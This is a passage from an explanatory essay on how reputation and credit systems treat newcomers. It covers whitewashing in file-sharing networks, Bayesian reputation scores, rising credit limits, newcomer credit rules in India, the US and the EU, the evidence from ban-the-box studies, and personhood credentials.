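The case for dues is strongest when new names are free, the population is large and mistakes happen. If players can't change names, a system can trust newcomers and punish only those who misbehave, and welfare returns to 1, apart from the effect of mistakes. Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to limit name changes, an entry fee and an anonymous identifier that each person can obtain only once. Both are covered in the section on identity checks, deposits and vouching.

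A system can also charge for new names instead of making names permanent. Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* studies a player who cooperates with every stranger and afterwards copies the partner's last move. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and exploiting a cooperator earns 5. A whitewasher, who cheats and then takes a new name, always beats this player if new names are free. But if the players have a 90% chance of meeting for another round, a price of a little over 2 per name makes whitewashing unprofitable, because the price only has to exceed the extra gain from cheating, adjusted for the chance that the game ends.

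Friedman and Resnick note that a new name takes only a few keystrokes online, while changing identity in ordinary life is a complex process that often involves governments. A lender that checks applicants' legal identity therefore has less need to distrust newcomers than a marketplace that accepts any email address. The incentive argument better supports a waiting period for new accounts or email domains than an automatic refusal for credit invisible borrowers, unless fabricated identities easily pass the lender's checks.

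Collective responsibility can work in a small population. With 20 players and one slip per thousand moves, about 98% of periods pass without a slip. Friedman and Resnick describe an equilibrium in which newcomers pay dues only after a period in which somebody broke the convention, so newcomers to a group this small would nearly always get full trust. In a large system, they almost never would. If nobody ever made a mistake or caused trouble for fun, a population of any size could rely on the threat of universal defection instead of dues.

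If more than roughly 38% of players leave each period, the formula for q exceeds 1. Even exploiting newcomers at every opportunity for one period would then not deter a cheat, because too few cheats would still be around to be exploited.

### Whitewashing in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks of the early 2000s were a natural place to study the problem because joining was free and many users contributed nothing. Feldman and Chuang's *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* cites measurements showing that about 70% of Gnutella users shared no files in 2000 and that 85% were free riders by 2005.

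Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, simulated a file-sharing network. Each download added 7 points to the recipient's score and took 1 from the provider's, so the best possible average score was 6 per round. In the standard set-up, a third of the players always helped, a third never did, and a third helped others according to how much they had contributed. Players could switch to strategies that seemed to score better. In the whitewashing tests, those who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

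When the reciprocating players always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed completely. Refusing all strangers worked well if everyone could see a shared history of who had helped whom. It failed when players knew only how others had treated them, because two reciprocators who met as strangers refused each other and then had no reason to stop. Even with shared history, refusal failed if the population began without unconditional helpers. Someone has to help a stranger first, and in the paying-dues model newcomers do this by cooperating while they are being exploited.

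Feldman and Chuang's paper on cheap pseudonyms finds a much larger loss from distrust. In a second model, players help others who have a good image and help strangers with probability p. They can beat whitewashers only if p is below one half, and once the whitewashers are gone, welfare is proportional to p. A population that helps strangers 40% of the time therefore loses 60% of the possible benefit, compared with 5% in Friedman and Resnick's model with α at 0.1. Much of the difference comes from how the two models keep records. Feldman and Chuang's players lose their good image whenever they refuse someone, even a stranger they had reason to distrust, and others then refuse them. Friedman and Resnick's veterans keep their good standing when they collect dues. The threshold of one half also assumes that half the players start with a good image. If all of them do, players can help strangers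 more than half the time and still beat whitewashers.

Distrusting newcomers does less harm when people stay longer, both in simulations and in theory. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found that penalizing all newcomers hurt performance significantly only when turnover was high, which fits the pattern in the table above.

The 2004 simulations of stranger policies also tested a policy between trusting all strangers and refusing them all. Each player kept a running ratio of the help that recent strangers had given to the help they had taken, and helped the next stranger with that probability. With shared history, this adaptive policy did as well as refusing all strangers until about 10% of players were leaving every round. It did no better, as one would expect from Friedman and Resnick's theorem. With private histories,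 it did much better than refusal because it let cooperation start.

The adaptive policy can still penalise an honest newcomer for other people's behaviour. In the simulations, the ratio was based on only about ten recent acts of giving and taking. If a player begins by helping every stranger, and the next three strangers take a file and give nothing, the chance that the player helps the fourth drops to about 60%, however generous the fourth would have been.

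## The case for treating missing history as uncertainty

Dues penalize newcomers for what other people might do under new names. The alternative is to treat a missing record as a reason to be less sure about someone, rather than score it as misconduct. An established customer with 1,000 transactions, 30 of which went wrong, has a risk close to 3%. A newcomer from the hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants could have a risk of 2%, 60% or 95%, and the system can't yet tell which. It still has to start with an estimate and decide how much to stake while that estimate is unreliable.

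### Which prior to start from

One influential starting number comes from a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online markets. If a trader has had r good outcomes and s bad ones, the expected chance that the next one is good is:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system adds one to the number of good outcomes and divides by the total number of outcomes plus two, so seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The system is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible probability is, given the outcomes so far. Before any outcomes arrive, the curve is flat (a uniform prior) and the score is 0.5, which Jøsang and Ismail call a neutral rating.

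A starting score of 0.5 is neutral between the labels "good" and "bad", but it is harsh as an estimate of risk. It implies that half of newcomers' transactions go wrong, when the figure in the invented pool is 11.5%. It also ranks newcomers below some people with bad records, since a trader with six good outcomes and four bad ones scores 0.58. An older system, Sporas, is harsher still. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that Sporas gives newcomers the minimum score so that nobody gains by changing identity, which builds newcomers' dues into the score.

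A company could instead assign newcomers the 3% risk of its established customers, but it would then expect 300 bad transactions from the pool and get 1,152. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest starting newcomers at the community-wide average, which the operator can adjust to make entry easier or harder. With 90,000 established customers in the community, the average risk is 3.9%, about a third of the newcomers' real rate.

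The most accurate single figure is the newcomers' own rate, which the system can learn from how earlier newcomers turned out. The stranger-adaptive policy in the file-sharing simulations works this way. Feldman and colleagues argue that any fixed level of generosity to strangers will fail, because it will be too stingy when most strangers are honest and too generous when most are whitewashers. A version for risk would treat the current rate as a summary of k recent outcomes and fold in each new one:

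new rate = (k × old rate + 1) / (k + 1) after a bad transaction

new rate = (k × old rate) / (k + 1) after a clean one

With k at 10, as in the simulations, one bad transaction by a newcomer would raise the next newcomer's starting risk from 11.5% to 19.6%. With k at 1,000 it would rise only to 11.6%, but the starting risk would take about 700 newcomers to reflect half of any jump in fraud, compared with about seven when k is 10. The rule also works only if the system accepts some newcomers, if necessary as a deliberate trial, because refused applicants produce no results.

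An operator can also estimate separate rates for groups of newcomers, such as those who signed up through a particular shop. Small groups give unreliable rates, so statisticians use shrinkage, which pulls each group's rate towards the rate of the whole pool, and pulls harder the less data the group has. If the pool's 11.5% is given the weight of 50 transactions, a group with 20 transactions, all clean, gets a rate of 8.2%. A group with 2,000 transactions, 40 of them bad, gets 2.2%, close to its own 2%.

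Shrinkage helps honest newcomers most when the groups separate them from offenders. But newcomers are still judged by other people's behaviour. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, cites a study by Tadelis in which members inherit their group's reputation, good or bad. A group defined by postcode or nationality could stand in for a legally protected characteristic.

### How many clean transactions it takes

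Jøsang and Haller's version of the formula separates the starting estimate from the weight it carries. Written for risk, with a as the base rate and C as the weight:

risk = (s + C × a) / (r + s + C)

C is the number of imaginary past transactions that the starting estimate is worth. With a at 0.5 and C at 2, the formula is the original beta formula. If the system starts from the pool's 11.5% and gives it the weight of 10 transactions, a newcomer's risk after n clean transactions is 1.15 / (10 + n). The newcomer therefore needs 29 clean transactions to fall below the established customers' 3%.

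A system that knew the make-up of the pool could apply Bayes' rule to the three types. Of the applicants whose first transaction is clean, 8,428 are true newcomers, 400 are returning offenders and 20 are fabricated identities. The risk on their next transaction is 4.8%. After two clean transactions, 8,259 true newcomers, 160 returning offenders and one fabricated identity remain, and the risk on the next one is 3.1%.

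| Starting estimate | Risk at the start | After one clean transaction | After two | Clean transactions needed to fall below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, weight 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 32 |
| Pool's rate, weight 10 | 11.5% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 29 |
| Pool's rate, weight 2 | 11.5% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 6 |
| Three known types | 11.5% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 3 |

Nearly all of the difference between 29 and 3 comes from the weight. Using a weight of 10 means assuming that newcomers are fairly alike, each with a risk around 11.5%, so one clean transaction reveals little about any of them. But each applicant in this pool is either quite safe or very dangerous, so a single transaction reveals much more about which kind an applicant is. The weight that matches the spread of risks in the pool is about 0.72, which makes the beta formula also give 4.8% after one clean transaction and 3.1% after two.

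So a designer who picks a weight of 10 because it seems prudent makes the probation about ten times as long as this pool calls for. Operators can instead set the weight by looking at what newcomers do next. In the invented pool, 63% of applicants whose first transaction goes wrong would also fail on the second, against 4.8% of those whose first was clean. A weight of 10 implies about 20% and 10.5%. Real pools may be less sharply divided, in which case a longer probation makes sense.

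Both calculations assume that offenders cheat at a steady rate from the first transaction, so neither number holds if offenders deliberately behave well at first. If all 1,400 of them wait, a clean record no longer helps identify honest newcomers. Offenders would be more likely to have one, because honest people sometimes have a transaction go wrong by accident. Offenders start as 14% of the pool, and after 29 transactions they would be about 23% of the accounts with a clean record.

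Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail propose giving less weight to old feedback and more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that sellers can't earn trust for an expensive sale through a string of trivial ones.

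The 2004 file-sharing simulations support discounting old behaviour. When players kept long histories, cooperation thrived for about 600 rounds, until one player with a good record began to cheat. Others noticed the cheat's high score and began cheating too, and cooperation eventually collapsed. When players relied on recent behaviour, they caught such traitors quickly. But discounting old behaviour also turns inactive people back into newcomers. In Jøsang and Haller's version, which discounts ratings period by period, an honest trader's score drifts back to the base rate after they stop trading.

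### Keeping "unknown" apart from "bad"

A single risk figure does not show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer assigned the pool's 11.5% risk gets the same figure as a customer for whom 23 of 200 transactions went wrong, even though the newcomer's figure is based on none of their own transactions.

Subjective logic, a method that Jøsang developed, records the difference. It describes a statement, such as "this person's next transaction will go well", with a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With the usual weight of 2, they come from the record like this:

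b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected chance that the statement is true is b + a × u, where a is now the base rate of good outcomes, 88.5% in this pool. The less evidence there is, the more this estimate depends on the base rate.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected chance of a good outcome | Risk after one more clean transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
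| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 88.5% | 7.7% |
| Customer with 23 failures in 200 | 0.876 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 88.5% | 11.4% |

The newcomer's disbelief is zero because there is no evidence against them. As the last column shows, the company would learn a lot about the newcomer from one small transaction, and almost nothing about the customer. The newcomer is therefore worth a trial, while the company should charge the customer more or refuse them.

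Recording missing history as uncertainty doesn't by itself end the penalty for it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Cairn gives anything unrated a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, so users can distinguish it from a tool that works half the time. But by default Cairn leaves low-confidence entries out of its recommendations, so a new tool may not get used enough to earn ratings.

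The right decision also depends on the stakes. Jøsang illustrates this with a worn rope. Someone might refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, yet use it in a real fire, even though the rope is equally likely to break. A payment company that puts a newcomer's risk at 11.5% can likewise accept a $20 purchase and decline one of $2,000. Jøsang describes a scheme by Manchala that uses a table in which larger transactions require a better history.

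### Limits that rise with evidence

A system can treat missing history as uncertainty by capping exposure at first and raising the cap as evidence arrives. American card issuers do this on a large scale and call it "low-and-grow". According to the Federal Reserve's *More Credit, More Debt* (2026), borrowers with scores below 600 start with an average limit of $700, which the issuer may raise over the following years. Many of these borrowers have bad records rather than no history, so the figure illustrates the method better than it shows how issuers treat newcomers.

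The same Federal Reserve research (2026) found that about 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, adding about $160 billion of available credit, and that banks initiate about 80% of the increases. The Philadelphia Fed's *When Credit Card Holders Open a Second Line of Credit* reports that issuers also raise a new borrower's limit after another lender grants a second card, which they take as a good sign. But not every increase rewards good evidence. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026) points out that borrowers who carry a balance tend to be more profitable, which gives banks another reason to offer them more credit.

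The invented pool shows why a rising cap can beat both refusal and full trust. Suppose the company earns 6% on each clean transaction, loses the whole amount on a bad one, and closes any account after its first bad transaction. If every applicant spends $500 from the start, the company loses about $311,000 in the first round and earns $39,000 in the second. If it caps the first transaction at $50 and the second at $500, it loses about $31,000 in the first round and still earns $39,000 in the second. That leaves it about $8,000 ahead, while refusing everyone would have earned nothing. Later rounds are more profitable because most offenders are gone.

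The main objection is that attackers will exploit any lenient start. An account whose first transaction went wrong has a 63% risk and a new account has an 11.5% risk, so the owner does better to return under a new name. The scheme in the last paragraph would also fail against patient offenders. If all 1,400 offenders made one clean $50 purchase and then took $500 each, the company would lose about $516,000 over the two rounds.

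Low limits can themselves discourage people from starting again. Ghosh and Ray (2016), in *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets*, model lenders who don't share credit histories, so a borrower can default on one and move to the next. Small first loans limit what a lender can lose to an unknown borrower, and they also deter default, because a defaulter has to go back to them. They are enough of a deterrent only if enough borrowers would default on any terms, since the presence of those borrowers gives each lender a reason to keep first loans small. If there are too few, lenders also have to turn some borrowers away at random.

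The cap must rise no faster than the good the account has already done if it is to stop patient offenders. Resnick and Sami design such a rule in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, for sites that recommend books or films, where people use fake accounts to push their own products. Under this rule, the harm an account can do with its next rating never exceeds the good its earlier ratings did, plus a small constant. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, has a simpler cap that limits a newcomer's influence until the newcomer has completed a set number of interactions.

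Under Resnick and Sami's rule, the payment company would allow each account $50 plus whatever it had earned from that account. An offender who makes one clean purchase earns the company $3 and can then take $53, so the net loss is still $50. Making more clean purchases first wouldn't increase the loss. The rule burdens honest newcomers, who would need 40 clean purchases at their full limit to reach a limit of $500. With a 2% chance of failure on each purchase, fewer than half would get there without one.

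The cap also limits only the loss per identity, so the company's total exposure is the cap times the number of identities an attacker can create. With a $50 allowance, 1,400 identities can cost it $70,000 and 20,000 identities can cost it $1 million. To hold the loss at $70,000 against 20,000 identities, it would have to cut the allowance to $3.50, which is too little to give new users a useful start.

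Resnick and Sami prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their setting. The useful information that the system must discard from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the total damage the operator will tolerate. Preparing for ten times as many fakes therefore adds a fixed amount to the loss. But if attackers can create unlimited accounts, any system that withstands them has to ignore honest raters altogether. Caps can protect a lenient start only if something else, such as an identity check or a charge for each new account, limits how many accounts one person can open.

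## The case for forbidding the penalty

Better starting estimates and rising caps soften the newcomer penalty but don't remove it. A stricter view is that the law should forbid lenders and insurers to turn people away for lacking a record they had no chance to build.

Part of the case is the circular problem Christopher faced when she applied for her first card. After ten refusals, an applicant's file contains no more evidence than it did after the first, yet it may look worse because an empty file is more unusual at 30 than at 18. This argument calls for giving applicants a way to get a first loan, but it doesn't rule out a low limit or a higher price on that loan.

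Supporters also argue that people without a record have usually done nothing wrong. Lenders can reply that a refusal isn't a punishment, and that insurers charge young drivers more without accusing them of anything. But an applicant who can't get a mortgage loses the home whatever the lender meant by refusing. This argument is broader than the one about circularity, because it applies to worse terms as well as refusals.

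The third claim is that lenders should judge people as individuals. But every score rests on how other people behaved. A borrower with a spotless twenty-year file scores well because other borrowers with such files repaid. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), argued that decisions which look individual nearly always depend on generalisations of this kind. The newcomer lacks control, because a borrower with a file can change their score by paying or failing to pay, while a newcomer can do nothing until a lender accepts them. The claim makes most sense as a demand that lenders look at things the applicant can affect, such as income, rent and spending.

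### India: advice that lenders must consider

On 6 January 2025 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gathered its rules on credit reporting into one *Master Direction* (2025). Its best practices include the advice that first-time borrowers' applications "should not be rejected just because they have no credit history". Pankaj Chaudhary, a junior finance minister, told the lower house of parliament that the Reserve Bank "has advised" lenders to follow this, according to Outlook Money's *Finance Ministry Issues Clarification on CIBIL Score for Borrowers*. But in a written reply to the upper house on 9 December 2025, reproduced in Upstox's *No credit history, no loan* (2025), he wrote that the Reserve Bank "mandates" it.

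The Direction supports the first description. Lenders "shall take into account" the best practices when they write or review their policies, with their board's approval. In the next sentence, the Reserve Bank of India used a stronger phrase, "shall adhere to", for asset reconstruction companies, which buy bad loans. A bank whose board never considered the practice would be in breach and could be penalised, but one whose board considered it and still kept a cautious policy would have a good defence. Lenders are therefore legally bound to consider the advice, but not to follow it.

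In October 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) published a draft for commercial banks that would restate the existing instructions "as-is". The draft moved the practice from an annex into the main text and kept the words "take into account". The final Directions followed, and the Reserve Bank updated them in July 2026.

Even as a binding rule, the sentence would leave lenders plenty of room. It covers rejection "just because" there is no history, so a bank can still reject an applicant for missing history combined with a short time in the job. Under the same Direction, lenders are to obtain credit reports so that they base decisions on the information available. The government has also stressed that there is no official minimum score and that each lender's board sets its loan policy. BIIA's *Banks turn to alternate data sources than credit score for loans* reports that the bureau score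 has a weight of 15% in Indian home loans and 20% in vehicle and personal loans. With weights like these, a missing score could lead a bank to reject a borderline application without being the only reason.

A firmer rule in the Direction bars Indian credit bureaus from reporting that a lender declined an application, because other lenders could treat that as a reason to decline the applicant too. Applicants with no credit history still have empty files, but refusals can't add negative records to them.

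### American mortgages: a right to apply, with exceptions

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages that private lenders make. Handbook 4155.1, an older handbook from its parent department, told lenders that they could not reject an application because the borrower lacked a credit history or had chosen not to use credit. Lenders could build a substitute report from regular payments such as rent and utilities, and in some cases from regular savings deposits. They could not use the substitute to improve a poor record, so the rules treated borrowers with no credit history differently from those with a poor one.

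In its current handbook, 4000.1, FHA still forbids refusing people because they have no credit score, but it keeps part of the penalty by setting tighter terms. A person must assess the application instead of software, and the borrower can normally spend no more than 31% of income on housing and 43% on all debts. FHA sets the same limits for people with scores below 580. Borrowers at 580 or above can go as high as 40% and 50% if they have enough other factors in their favour.

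Lenders can also refuse applicants without credit scores even when a government program would accept them. *FHA Overlays* (2026), one mortgage company's extra conditions for FHA loans, requires every borrower to have at least one credit score. An applicant whose loan FHA would insure based on rent receipts can't get it there. The US Department of Agriculture's *Credit Analysis*, a handbook chapter on the rural mortgages the department guarantees, expressly allows lenders to add their own criteria. Lenders have some reason to do so, since a manual assessment takes longer and government backing may not cover every cost of a default.

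The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which guarantees home loans for people who have served in the armed forces, comes closest to the no-fault argument. Under its rule, in eCFR's *Underwriting standards, processing procedures, lender responsibility, and lender certification*, a lender can find a recently discharged veteran's credit satisfactory even though the veteran "may have had no opportunity" to develop a credit history. The same applies to people who prefer to pay cash and to some who became wary of borrowing after a bankruptcy. In these cases the absence of history "will not generally be viewed as an adverse factor". Only applicants with a bankruptcy or other bad entries need evidence of rent or utility payments.

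VA protects people who chose not to borrow as well as people who couldn't. But when a veteran's debts exceed the usual limit, a lender can cite "excellent long-term credit" as one reason to approve the loan anyway, and a veteran new to credit doesn't have that.

Another American housing programme takes the opposite position. *Indicators of Unacceptable Credit* (2023), a page from the Agriculture Department's handbook on rural housing loans, puts "little or no credit history" first in its list, ahead of late payments. An applicant can overcome this with cancelled cheques or statements from third parties who are not related to the household. A newcomer with good paperwork might get a loan under either rule, but the Agriculture Department makes the applicant explain the gap, whereas VA presumes that it is harmless.

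### California: no surcharge for never having been insured

California's rule on car insurance covers price as well as access. Under the state's insurance code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the absence of prior cover, "in and of itself, shall not be a criterion" for rates, premiums, insurability or a good-driver discount. Voters adopted the rule in 1988 as part of Proposition 103. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that defends the measure, says the aim was to avoid discouraging uninsured drivers from buying cover. This is the circularity argument, with the added reason that other motorists pay when an uninsured driver hits them.

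The code bars insurers from penalising drivers for having no insurance history, but it requires them to base premiums mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of driving experience, in that order. Another section reserves the good-driver discount, worth at least 20%, for people who have held a licence for three years. An experienced driver who has never had a policy gains a lot from the ban. A new driver still pays more for inexperience, which is at least closer to what the insurer wants to predict.

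Insurers barred from charging drivers more for having no previous cover have tried to offer discounts for continuous cover instead. Suppose everyone's premium is $1,000 and drivers with continuous cover get 10% off. They pay $900 and newcomers pay $1,000. An insurer could produce the same bills with a base price of $900 and a surcharge of about 11% for having no previous cover. In 2010 and 2012, California voters rejected ballot measures to allow such discounts. Any rule that forbids only a penalty for missing history has this weakness, because every reward for having a record leaves people without one relatively worse off.

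### The European Union: rules for how the lender decides

European law doesn't forbid lenders to count a missing score against an applicant, but it regulates the evidence and procedure they use. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders must assess whether the consumer can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They consult a credit database where necessary and may not use social networks as a source. The required evidence is therefore available for a newcomer with a salary and a bank account, even if their credit file is empty.

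The Directive also allows lenders to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a lender with too little evidence must refuse even if it would like to lend. When a lender uses software in the assessment, the consumer can ask for a person to step in, get an explanation, put their own case and request a review of the decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also limits decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned Germany's largest credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so a bureau can't avoid the rule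 by leaving the final decision to the bank. A bank whose software automatically rejects applicants who have no score is clearly making an automated decision too.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A European newcomer refused for short residence can therefore argue that they should be told how much longer they needed to have lived there, whereas an American notice can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

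### The lenders' reply

Lenders object that a ban removes a useful signal. In the invented scorecard from the section on how systems penalise newcomers, 100 of the 1,050 borrowers with no repayment record defaulted, against 400 of the other 8,950. If each default costs $1,000, a borrower without a record costs the lender about $95 on average, and one with a record about $45. Under a ban the lender might charge everyone the overall average of $50, which would save each newcomer about $45 and cost every other borrower about $5.

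On those numbers a ban looks cheap, but the lender has a reason to evade it, because it saves $45 for each newcomer it can discourage. The lender can't ask whether applicants have a record, but it may know their age, their postcode and how long they have held their job. If these are worse predictors than the missing record was, the lender makes more mistakes, and some of them harm people who merely resemble newcomers.

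The best evidence on this comes from hiring. Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records at the start of an application. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men in one group have a record, and 100 of 1,000 in another. An employer who can see the records and rejects anyone who has one can still interview 700 men from the first group and 900 from the second. If the law hides the records, each man in the first group has, as far as the employer can tell, a 30% chance of having one. An employer who will accept no more than a 20% chance rejects the whole group, including the 700 men without records.

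Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested the effect of ban-the-box laws by sending about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were young men with distinctively Black or white names. At companies that had asked about criminal records, white applicants at first got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the companies removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. The study couldn't measure who would have been hired, but because the names were assigned at random, the callback gap is hard to explain by anything other than the names.

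Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used the different dates on which places adopted the laws to estimate their effect on employment. They found that the laws cut the probability of employment for young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. When Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the dating of the laws, the estimate from the same survey hardly changed, but a much larger survey showed no clear effect. Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws raised public employment among people with convictions by about 30% and found no sign of discrimination against young minority men. Recruiters do seem to use race as a substitute for the missing criminal history when deciding whom to call back, but how many jobs are lost as a result is still in dispute.

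Research on bans on employer credit checks supports the same conclusion and applies more directly to newcomers. *"No More Credit Score"* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) found that state bans raised employment by 2.3% to 3.3% in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. Employers responded by asking for more education and experience in their job advertisements, and experience is another form of history that a 20-year-old often lacks. People under 22 and Black workers ended up relatively worse off.

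Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found in *Deleting a Signal* that Black jobseekers became less likely to find work under the same bans. They explain that a ban hurts groups for whom the banned information was more accurate than what employers use in its place. If interviews are a less reliable guide to Black applicants than credit reports are, removing the reports harms those applicants even when the reports look unfair.

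### Why hiding a bad record differs from ignoring a blank

All of these laws hide bad records, so they are an imperfect test of a ban on penalizing missing history. When an employer can't see convictions, an applicant with a clean record can no longer prove it. But when a lender has to ignore an empty file, borrowers with good files can still show them, and only newcomers are left to be sorted by cruder signals such as postcode. If the lender used to refuse all newcomers, this sorting can't reduce the number accepted, though it can make the choice among them unfair. Some newcomers could end up worse off if the old policy only took off a few points.

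The closest test in lending also concerns bad records. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) worked out how this changed the risk a lender would predict for each borrower. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had short borrowing histories. People whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less, those whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Deleting the defaults harmed some honest people with thin files because lenders could no longer identify the defaulters. An Indian or American rule that protects empty files but leaves defaults visible avoids this particular harm.

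### When group statistics fill the gap

A Finnish case shows how lenders can sort applicants by cruder signals. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase of building materials. He had no payment defaults on record, and Finland, like France, had only a register of defaults at the time. The company scored him on the payment behaviour of people who shared his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without looking at his income or finances.

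Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided the case in March 2018. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. The tribunal found that the company would have granted the credit if the applicant had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. It held that he had suffered discrimination and prohibited the company from continuing the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000. A real average difference between the groups did not justify refusing a man whose own record was clean.

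Svea Ekonomi had not lost a signal to a ban, so the case doesn't prove that bans cause discrimination. It does suggest that a rule against penalising missing history needs a second rule about what may be used instead. Anti-discrimination law provides part of that second rule by protecting characteristics such as sex and language, but it may not cover a postcode or a short time in a job. Income and spending are fairer replacements, and the European Directive calls for them, but they cost more to check, which matters a good deal on a loan of a few hundred euros.

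### Whether approvals rose

There is little public evidence that any of these rules led to more newcomers being accepted. India's practice has existed in its present form since 2025 at the latest, and the European rules have applied for only weeks. The effect of Proposition 103's clause on prior cover can't be isolated because the measure also ordered a general cut in premiums and made insurers seek approval for new rates.

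Approvals under the FHA and VA rules would also be hard to interpret, because people who expect a refusal don't apply, and lenders that demand a score may turn others away before they complete an application. One lender requires FHA borrowers to have a credit score, which is evidence that the rule does not reach everyone it covers, though a single company's conditions can't show how common this is. A fair test would send matched enquiries to many lenders, as Agan and Starr did with employers, varying only whether the applicant has a credit file.

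## The case for replacing history with identity checks, deposits and vouching

A good record discourages cheating because a cheater would lose it. Those who want to replace history argue that a newcomer can put something else at risk from the first day, such as money, a name they can't replace, or the standing of a friend who vouches for them. Most of these substitutes also make it harder for one person to open many accounts. Low starting limits can't prevent that, and they need something else to prevent it if they are to work.

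### A fee for each new name

The simplest substitute is an entry fee. Friedman and Resnick suggest charging for each new name, so that a cheat who drops one name has to pay for the next. Players can then trust newcomers without collecting dues from them. If the operator shares the fees among the players, the average player gets their money back, but some players would stay only for the payouts, and people who expect to leave soon would lose out. The operator could avoid both problems by keeping the fees or giving them to charity, but then no single fee would suit both rich and poor players.

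In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten periods on average and can earn 1 in each, so joining is worth 10 and poor players join only if the fee is below that. Money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being there next period, when they would have to pay the fee again for a new name. That works as a deterrent only if the fee is above 111, so no fee that poor players would pay would deter wealthy players from cheating.

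### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one name per community, and nobody can connect the name to the person. Members trust anyone with such a name until that person misbehaves, and distrust everyone else. Because offenders can't get a second name, newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment before they are trusted. The name costs almost nothing, so the poor can join too.

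The intermediary doesn't have to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain how with the analogy of a sealed envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a name before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so the applicant now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Software does the same with a blind signature. An intermediary that sees a new name appear a minute after handling a request can still guess whose it is, but applicants can prevent this by waiting a random time before using the name.

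Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) revive the idea in *Personhood credentials* as a defence against AI-run accounts. They propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms.

Friedman and Resnick thought each community needed a single intermediary, unless competing intermediaries shared their lists of who had already received a name. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body has too much power. This weakens the limit on identities per person, since a site that accepts credentials from five issuers lets a determined offender return four times.

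A personhood credential shows that a person is behind an account and lets a service keep out somebody it has banned. It doesn't show that the person can afford a loan or will deliver the goods. It suits forums and marketplaces better than lenders, who need a legal name to collect a debt. It could still help a bank spot one person using many accounts. World, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, launched tools for banks in October 2026, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

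### Can people sell their one name?

Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their real identity. But Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that Idena, a later network that verified people with tests they all took at the same time, ended up with members renting out their keys. People risk much less by renting out a key that proves only that they are human than by lending a passport. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it.

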